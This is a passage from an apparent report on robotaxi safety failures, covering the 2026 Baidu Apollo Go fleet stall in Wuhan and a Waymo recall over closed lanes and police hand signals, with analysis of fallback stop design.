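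In Wuhan, China, the fallback itself caused the problem when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road on 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). According to Caixin Global (2026), the suspected failure triggered safety stops, which stranded some passengers on an expressway and led to minor collisions but no injuries. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours, with cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but on an expressway the stopped car is a hazard and its passengers have no safe way to leave. A fleet-wide failure starts the same fallback in every car at once, wherever each one is.

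In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two faults. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had banned Waymo's cars from its motorways earlier that month, and that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide. The hand-signal fault was in the condition for ending a stop. A car can recognise an officer's signal and brake correctly, but still drive into the intersection because its software stops applying the signal too early.
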